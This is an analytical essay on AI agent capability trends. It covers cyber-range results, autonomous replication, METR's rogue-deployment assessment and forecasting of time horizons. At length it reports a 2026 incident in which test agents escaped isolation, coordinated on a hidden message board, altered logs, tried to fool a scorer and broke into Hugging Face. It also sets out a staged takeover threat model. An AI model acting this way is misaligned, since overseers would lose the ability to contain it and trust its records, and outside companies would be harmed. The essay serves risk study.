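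In August 2024, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 with the same limit on how much text it could process, and 16 when AISI raised the limit tenfold. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps under the higher limit and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It failed to complete a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers before reaching the industrial ones.

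Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in nearly a third of its attempts, though it averaged 22. It was still improving when it reached the budget limit, and AISI expected that it would have done better with a larger budget, so spending more would close part of the gap to a harder target.

These ranges had no defenders, and an agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

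AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the hardest of them. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route through it, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

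*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. If other runs cost about the same, an attacker could try a thousand networks for about $50,000. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

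The result has important caveats. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so a member of the public couldn't get the same help just by asking. An error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching. Twelve successes in twelve runs on the same network are strong evidence of a high success rate there (a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve), but another network might have no weakness the model could find.

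Even so, between April and December the best result rose from 3 in 10 on a weak network to 12 in 12 on a better protected one. This supports the earlier judgment that agents have most of the abilities needed for aimed damage. The large remaining uncertainty is what happens when competent defenders respond, which tests on simulated networks without defenders can't settle. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is a different kind of evidence.

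The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also calculates a time horizon for cyber tasks. Its *Trends Report* put the doubling time at roughly eight months at most. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about sixfold a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was only 16 minutes, but AISI had limited the model to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) per task, a fortieth of the limit for The Last Ones, and says that this understates what the best models can do. The growth rate is probably more useful than the length of the horizon, for the same reasons as with METR's horizons.

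### What later results do to the October 2026 review

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review published in October 2026, seems much more doubtful about autonomous replication. It rates the evidence for it as "Speculative", its lowest grade. The review considers only two studies, by Pan and colleagues and by AISI, and finds that their results conflict.

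Three of the review's authors independently judged whether each study measured the right ability, covered enough of it and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. Both studies got a mark of reasonable on the first question and "proceed with caution" on the other two. That made Pan and colleagues' paper weak evidence for replication and RepliBench weak evidence against it. The review's fixed procedure grades a claim "Speculative" when roughly equal numbers of weak studies support and oppose it.

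The two results conflict less than the grade suggests. Pan and colleagues tested whether agents could copy themselves when they already had access, and many could. RepliBench also tests whether agents can pass identity checks, obtain well-guarded parameters and stay in place, and the agents of early 2025 fell short there. The same agent could therefore succeed in the first study and fall short in the second. The review calls the studies complementary because one tests many separate tasks and the other tests fewer, more integrated ones.

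The review's search for studies also ended in August 2025, earlier than its date suggests, so it omits the May 2026 replication paper and all the range results above. Readers are invited to score new studies by the same rules. If the May paper got the same marks as Pan and colleagues' study, which seems fair given its artificial targets, two studies would support replication and one would count against it. The review graded another ability, a model's awareness of its own situation, with three studies for and two against, so a majority of one is apparently enough. The verdict on replication would then move up a grade to "Weakly plausible".

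The more important part of the review's verdict still holds. According to the review, neither study shows an agent replicating over a sustained period, without human help, through realistic obstacles such as acquiring resources and evading detection. The May paper doesn't show this either, because the copies ran on machines that the researchers had provided and nobody tried to remove them. Agents have since broken into better protected networks, but those tests ended once the agents had control. None of these tests required an agent to pay its own costs or to survive for weeks while people searched for it.

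The review acknowledges that researchers may never be able to supply such evidence safely, so its absence doesn't show that agents lack the ability. The difficulty of testing safely also isn't evidence that agents can already survive outside, which nobody has shown.

The strongest results also come from different models. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a fairly secure network, but to replicate it would first have to obtain its own parameters, which OpenAI guards. The Qwen models can copy themselves freely, but they have done so only against targets that a beginner could break into. How long these abilities will stay in separate models depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up at hacking. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks. The UK AI Security Institute has since found a smaller gap, but it warns that this does not predict whether they will match the jumps that began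 with Mythos Preview. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026. If open-weight models do match those jumps, and again lag by 6 to 10 months from that date, a model with Astra's hacking ability will become available for anyone to download between March and July 2027.

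## Using incidents and company assessments as evidence

The agents that took over simulated networks had instructions to do so, and nobody tried to stop them. To learn what agents do without such instructions, or when somebody resists, researchers have to study how companies use agents and what happens when tests go wrong. Researchers learned a good deal from both in 2026, though AI companies control most of the evidence.

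### METR's look inside four companies

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk from AI agents working inside their organisations. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before acting). Each also shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published its Frontier Risk Report on all four in May.

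METR asked whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and keep it going. These closely match the capability, propensity and opportunity in Bengio and colleagues' account of loss of control. Some of the evidence came from a tester who, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an evil version of its model Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment without getting caught.

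METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Three conditions can each be plausible but unlikely to all hold at once. For example, if each independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

METR also expected possible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they grew nearly sixfold between March and December, so the finding about robustness is already dated.

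The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove or anonymise private information, and METR disclosed this only where it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies. It was slow to contest redactions, avoided comparing companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. This probably made the report too kind to the companies, so it is better evidence for the risks METR found than for the absence of others.

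### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof that the attack worked. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. To measure the most the models could do, it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests and switched off the filters that its public products use to block dangerous requests.

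About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the required flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. The agents rarely gave up, and some had budgets that let them run for days.

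The timeline below combines two reports published on 26 August, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another, and some reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gain administrator control of a shared internal system |
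| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents crashes the system; OpenAI discovers the break-in and takes the system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and hundreds join the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack |
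| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

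The agents got round their isolation, altered some records of their own actions and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in five days, and about 700 took part in the attack. One agent did much of the organising before the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced to it.

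In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been trying to steal the test's solutions. The outside investigators found that, within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would read the record of each run and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They spent most of their effort on ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked.

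OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records. The agents could have submitted the answers they had already generated and received full marks, so the attack was unnecessary even as a way of cheating.

The evidence on motive is mixed, though. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%, but the investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions.

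In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several login credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The breach was serious, but it caused far less than a billion dollars of damage.

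### How the companies found out, and who investigated

Hugging Face caught the intrusion using a language model that sorts security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

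Although OpenAI was running the agents, it took longer to understand what had happened. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not know about the breach until about a week later. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The clearest was the alert of 27 June, because the staff who investigated it saw that agents in a hacking test were using an internal system as a message board. The leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of those messages, even after the system crashed a week later.

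OpenAI then invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' raw chains of thought. They believe the transcripts cover the great majority of the agents' activity on the board.

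Three people could not read it all, since a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that the model lied to them but could not rule it out. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Wijk and colleagues also misread a term that kept appearing in the messages. They thought it was a phase of some large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

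The broad findings are still fairly reliable because thousands of messages and the two companies' own logs support them. Counts that depend on an AI model's interpretation of motives are less reliable.

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them about $400,000 of free use of its models. It could remove private information from their report, and it limited the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. It also agreed with them on what they would examine. They did not look into what are probably the three most useful questions for judging future danger: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether agents might do something worse in other circumstances.

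### What the attack shows about capability

The attack took place on a real company's systems, not the imitations used in earlier tests. It confirms that agents can find and combine security flaws outside a laboratory without a person directing each step.

Hugging Face is an unusually exposed target, however. Willison (2026) quotes the commentator Martin Alderson, who says that the company has an enormous attack surface because so many of its services run models and code that it has no reason to trust. The same agents might have failed against a company with fewer ways in, such as a bank, which doesn't offer to run strangers' programs. But the results of two more recent models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, on AISI's hardest simulated network suggest that agents are becoming more capable of breaking into less exposed targets.

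The attack also shows what agents can gain by sharing information. Suppose that each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of finding a way into a network. If they work separately, about seven will get in. If they share what works, all 700 can get in once one succeeds, and there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will if their attempts are independent. The attempts in the attack were not independent, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model, but sharing still helped. One agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, and within hours hundreds were using it.

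Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. A time horizon measured on single agents may therefore understate what a large group can do. But the agents also duplicated work, interfered with one another's projects and sometimes ignored requests to wait. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

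The incident is weaker evidence of how agents cope with competent defenders, since many of the agents had already stopped before Hugging Face locked out the rest. Nobody has established why, though the investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs. The remaining agents did not handle the lockout well. One decided that a server was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover. Agents had been better at getting past automatic checks, which gave them immediate feedback by blocking their next step.

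The agents did not keep a lasting presence at Hugging Face, which cut off their access and rebuilt the affected machines. At OpenAI, however, agents controlled an internal system from 26 June to 5 July, and on 13 July others took control of its replacement. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, regained control using material that the earlier agents had left behind. They could do this without the earlier agents having made a long-term plan. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

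This comes close to a small rogue deployment, but with the important difference that OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, even though it did not know what they were doing. They ran only as long as its tests continued. The July agents had much of the access they would have needed to keep running on secretly taken computing power, but they were trying to pass a test rather than to keep running. The case therefore supports METR's judgment about means and opportunity more strongly than its judgment about motive. It provides no direct evidence about self-replication, for which the controlled tests are still the better source.

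### What it shows about propensity

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions were to use only the intended flaw, and doing anything else would count as failure. In their chains of thought, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the height of the attack joined in.

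Some agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen access. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described its behaviour as somewhat cautious (Fortune, 2026).

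No agent warned a person. The investigators searched the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some agents reasoned that reporting the problem was not their task or that they had no way to report it, and they did not look for a way.

Agents rarely tried to hide from people either. They directed nearly all their deception at the imagined scorer and at automatic security checks. The clearest attempts to mislead humans included bland, false descriptions of what the agents had uploaded. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered records. Every alteration the investigators spotted was a small, obvious experiment, but they could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts it gave the investigators, unless those logs and the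 transcripts are different records.

The focus on a scorer is only partly reassuring, because a falsified record can mislead a human reader as well as a program. An agent that wanted to deceive people could use the same techniques, but it would also have to predict what a person would find suspicious, and these agents showed little sign of trying to do that.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. Its figures support part of this explanation. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. On average, each came up about 47 times as often as each of the other tasks. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

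In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its public products. In some cases, the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. That is a large improvement, but even a low rate can produce many cases over enough runs. If 3% of agents misbehaved before (an invented figure), a hundredfold reduction would leave 300 cases in a million runs of this kind. Most ordinary work would presumably produce fewer, since agents doing it aren't asked to hack anything.

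The conditions behind the attack are also more common than the word "outlier" suggests. People unknowingly give agents impossible tasks, and developers want agents to be persistent and to work in groups. OpenAI's review found that probing of forbidden systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common during one of the research model's training runs. In some cases the training had rewarded agents for such behaviour. The attack therefore looks more like something that training had encouraged for months than a freak event, though this may have been mostly true of one unusual model.

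Training also offers an explanation, other than loyalty, for the agents' most striking behaviour, which was to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the group. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to the message board. Many of the volunteers had also concluded that they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose.

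### "More than 50% of the way"

In an essay published the same week as the investigation, Cotra drew a much more alarming conclusion, which she said was her personal view. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited the tests it had to pass or opened an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days to undermine the scoring, and some of their projects outlasted the agents that started them.

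In the takeover Cotra describes, agents would begin by setting up a hidden deployment inside an AI company and tampering with the systems meant to detect it. The company would keep supplying computing power and developing better models, which the hidden agents would recruit. As employees handed over more of their work to AI, the agents could gain control of the company and the development of its later models. If governments and armed forces depended on those models by then, the agents might be able to take over those institutions too.

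Cotra expected the leading agents to be capable of a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months (by the end of February 2027). This forecast covers only the first step toward a takeover. Some readers took it as a forecast of the takeover itself and objected that robot armies, new weapons and the like could not be ready so soon.

The percentage is the weakest part of the argument. It isn't based on a defined scale, and what remains may include the hardest parts. Cotra was comparing the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, which mostly concern how agents tend to behave. A takeover would also require abilities such as misleading investigators for months and managing institutions. Tests are least informative about these abilities and probably overstate them. The figure is best read as a measure of how much the incident surprised Cotra, who knew the evidence well.

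Her forecast about rogue deployments has more support. METR judged small ones plausible in March, and the July agents gained deep access to OpenAI's systems. At the November doubling time, horizons about triple in six months. But a capable agent may not attempt a rogue deployment. OpenAI also says it has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring, so a deployment that would have survived in July might not survive in February.

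OpenAI could probably have prevented this attack by testing its agents on computers with no connection to anything else. But isolation would not help much with agents that do a company's daily work, because they need the company's code, data and computers to be useful. Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone was a "losing battle", since in six months agents with the same motivation will be much better at finding gaps. This assumes that developers' efforts to change that motivation fail.

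The agents do seem to have been simply trying too hard to complete a task, which is why others think it is wrong to call them rogue. But this explanation is less reassuring than it sounds. Krakovna argued in 2015 that systems with almost any goal would benefit from more resources, and 66 of the 100 agents in this sample showed a broader interest in gaining shared infrastructure or login details, which they sought to pass a test. An agent with a goal that took months would have a similar reason to seek them, and a reason to keep running.

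### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's also reached real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

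CNN reported a similar incident at Meta (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). The Indian Express reported that a Google model had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, September 2026). OpenAI also disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during hacking tests at two outside organisations, again with reduced safeguards.

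Four developers were involved, so the problem can't be a peculiarity of one company's training. Anthropic's models could mistake a real target for part of the exercise, because they had been told that everything was simulated and an error had left real targets within reach. OpenAI's agents in July had to get past their isolation themselves, and many wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. The July attack is therefore stronger evidence that agents will knowingly exceed their instructions, while Anthropic's cases show how much damage a mistaken belief could do. All of these incidents happened in hacking tests, where agents are already told to attack something.

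### How much an incident can prove

One incident can show that agents are capable of an action, as can one success in a whole-chain test. Estimating their propensity, or how often they take that action when they could, also requires counting the times they could have taken it and didn't.

The share of agents that joined the July attack depends on which agents are counted. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000 agents, the 700 attackers were between 0.8% and 3.5% of the total. Among agents active on the board around the height of the attack, more than 90% joined. The low figure includes agents that had solvable tasks or never found the board, and the high figure covers agents that arrived after others had shown them what to do. Neither percentage measures the chance that such an attack would begin in a fresh set of tests. For estimating that chance, the 700 agents are closer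 to one case than to 700, because they mostly shared one model and read the same messages.

A growing number of incidents doesn't prove that agents are getting worse, because nobody has published a count of comparable runs in which nothing happened. Companies are running far more agents than they did a year ago, and nine incidents in three million runs is the same rate as three in one million. Companies are also looking harder for incidents. After July, OpenAI searched millions of old runs for similar behaviour, and a search like that finds cases that would earlier have gone unnoticed.

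On the other hand, the public hears about only some failures. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that OpenAI's internal failures became known only because its agents hit another company. The timeline makes this plausible. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal systems and told the maker of the vulnerable software the next day, but it described the episode publicly only after the attack on Hugging Face. For example, if one in ten internal failures reaches an outside victim and only those become public, the true number is ten times the public one. The known cases will also be the most dramatic, so they are a poor guide to the typical failure.

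The first accounts of an incident need particular caution. OpenAI's statement of 21 July gave a motive that the outside investigators revised five weeks later. A week after that statement, the company said that no model planned for release had helped to attack Hugging Face. This may be accurate, but it gave no indication that a model related to Astra had taken control of systems inside OpenAI on 19 July. Even the full technical report omits the exact prompt that the agents received, as Forlini notes, though the investigators describe its main instructions. The investigators also write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

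Finally, OpenAI's public products have filters and instructions that the July agents lacked, so the attack probably overstates the risk from an ordinary customer's agent. But a criminal could create similar conditions by removing an open-weight model's safeguards, giving it a large budget and starting hundreds of copies that share what they find. The July conditions are a fair guide to attacks that people direct, where what the agents tend to do on their own hardly matters.

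## Estimating the time left at the present rate of improvement

With time horizons as the measure of ability, the earlier formula for how long agents need to reach a danger threshold becomes

time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold horizon / present horizon)

Suppose that a harmful project is as hard as a software task that would take one expert 2,000 hours, about a working year. The best agents have a horizon of roughly 40 hours, so it would have to grow 50-fold, which takes about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). At 3.6 months per doubling, the recent rate from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, agents would reach 2,000 hours in about 20 months, in August 2028. At the older rate of seven months, they would need about 40 months, until spring 2030.

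The 2,000-hour threshold is a guess, and a better one would be hard to make. But even a large error in it doesn't change the estimated date much.

| Difficulty of the project | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (a month of work) | 2 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 9 | 32 months | 63 months |

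A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at the faster rate. Two people who disagree by a factor of 100 about the difficulty of a project therefore disagree by only two years about when agents could do it. Similarly, if the present horizon of 40 hours is wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered possible, the date moves by about four months. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so using seven months instead of 3.6 nearly doubles it.

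Even with the logarithm, an error in the estimate matters more when the threshold is close. For a 160-hour project, the estimated wait is seven months, so an error of a year is longer than the wait.

### Fixed and growing discounts for real work

The same method can account for the difference between tests and real work. Naam's factor of 33 is almost exactly five doublings, so it adds about 18 months at the faster rate. Agents with a test horizon of 40 hours would have a real-work horizon of about 1.2 hours and would need 38 months to reach 2,000 hours, which puts the date in early 2030. If the 2,000-hour figure already allows for messy conditions, applying Naam's factor counts the same difficulty twice.

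This calculation assumes that the discount stays at 33. If it grows, real-work horizons double more slowly than test horizons, and each remaining doubling adds to the delay. For example, if the test horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the discount doubles every six months, the real-work horizon doubles every nine months (1/3.6 − 1/6 = 1/9), and the wait is eight years.

OpenAI's success rates for March and October 2026 give a rough idea of how fast real-work horizons have been growing. Each case in the table starts from 1.2 hours.

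| Growth of the real-work horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as the test horizon | 3.6 months | 38 months |
| As fast as OpenAI's 50% horizon | 5 months | 54 months |
| As fast as OpenAI's 80% horizon | 19 months | Nearly 17 years |
| The same, if October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35% | 8 months | About 7 years |

The last two rows differ by a decade because one success rate differs by two percentage points, so neither is reliable as a forecast. They do show that the optimists' best argument is a discount that keeps growing, which could delay danger by many years, whereas a large but fixed discount delays it by only a year or two. There is still little evidence for such growth.

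### Why steady progress can look sudden

Suppose an agent must get all 1,000 steps of a project right, and its chance of success is the same at each step and independent of the others. If that chance is 99%, it completes the project with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004% (one attempt in 23,000). If it is 99.9%, the agent completes the project 37% of the time.

The table shows what happens between these two points if the failure rate per step halves every 3.6 months.

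| Months from the start | Failures per step | Success at the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 3.6 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 7.2 | 0.25% | 8% |
| 10.8 | 0.125% | 29% |
| 14.4 | 0.0625% | 54% |

Someone who ran the whole project 100 times at each date would probably see no successes at first, then perhaps one, then about eight, 29 and 54, even though the agent improves at the same rate throughout. In the replication experiment described earlier, the success rate jumped from 16% to 81% between two Claude models after less noticeable gains on the separate steps.

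Testers can, in principle, avoid this kind of surprise by measuring the failure rate at each step, which shows the trend more than a year before the project succeeds half the time. To do this, they need to know what the steps are and run enough trials to distinguish a 99.5% success rate from a 99.75% one.

### Ord's half-life model

The 1,000-step project is a case of a more general model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

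S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the task's length in human time and h is the horizon. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do a day's task can't simply do two of them in a row.

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one fails the whole task. The subtasks can differ in length, as long as the chance of getting through an hour's work is the same whether we treat it as one subtask or sixty. The model also assumes that failures are independent, that an hour of one task is as hard as an hour of another, and that agents seldom recover from mistakes.

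Under the model, an 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, a 90% horizon about a seventh, a 99% horizon about a seventieth and a 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of a quarter of its 50% horizon, which roughly fits given the noise in the data. At the recent doubling time, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon did.

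People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer than it would have with a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would put their success rate at about 0.4% for 12-hour tasks, but it was more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures might combine strong and weak performers.

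Error recovery can greatly improve an agent's chance of success. If the 1,000-step agent with a 1% failure rate per step notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective failure rate falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing the whole project rises from 0.004% to 37%. But some mistakes, such as setting off an alarm, can't be undone. If an agent repairs every mistake on 950 of the steps but must get the other 50 right the first time, with a 99% chance on each, it succeeds 61% of the time. The number of steps where mistakes can't be undone may therefore matter more than the length of the project.

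In February 2026 Ord withdrew the claim of a constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis that added a second number, k, to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

This is the half-life model if k is 1, but if k is less than 1, the chance of failing per minute falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, an agent would succeed at 6% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 0.1% in the half-life model. On very short tasks, it would do worse than the half-life model predicts. If its 50% horizon were 40 hours, its 99% horizon would be about two minutes instead of 35. Ord called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", because curves that give very different answers fit the data about equally well.

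*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that differences between tasks can produce a falling curve of this kind by themselves. The curve therefore doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It succeeds at 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 45% success at four hours would imply only 4% at 16 hours. The failure rate is constant within each task, but almost all the successes at 16 hours come from the easier kind.

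Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. If an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, four successes in a row on a task are as likely as one success on a similar task four times as long. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, even if some tasks are harder than others. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs that found this horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. This suggests that failure rates rise during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view, or that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. Zhao's own results for five leading models on METR's original tasks give some support to the same conclusion, but the results on the newer tasks depend on how METR obtained the human times. This reasoning also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued, and checking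 that would require testing the same task at several lengths.

It is still unclear how well agents recover from errors, and the answer affects the date whenever an attacker would accept a success rate other than 50%. The table shows the recalculated time until agents can do the 2,000-hour project, assuming a present horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Success rate needed | Constant failure rate | Ord's revised curve (k = 0.6) | METR's curve, with GPT-5's slope |
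|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 20 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| 80% | 26 months | 30 months | 29 months |

The two-month figure is hard to believe. It would mean that an agent with a horizon of 54 hours could complete 5% of year-long projects, and there are no data on tasks even close to that far beyond an agent's horizon. Even so, the top row is a reason not to treat 20 months as the minimum for a group that can tolerate many failures.

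### Splitting a long project into short ones

An AI agent may not need a 2,000-hour time horizon to complete a 2,000-hour project. Cotra pointed out in March that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each action depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and teams nearly always divide projects that take years. Many large software projects may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

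If that were completely true, agents that could dependably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some would manage, assigning work and keeping records, while others carried it out. Agents with a 40-hour horizon are one doubling away from 80 hours, so the wait would be closer to four months than to 20. However, doing tasks dependably is a higher standard than succeeding half the time.

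Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work. Members of a team benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand it might take two months. Two months of work is about 320 hours. Getting there from 40 hours takes three doublings, which would take 11 months at the present rate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided work among hundreds of copies, but they duplicated work and got in one another's way.

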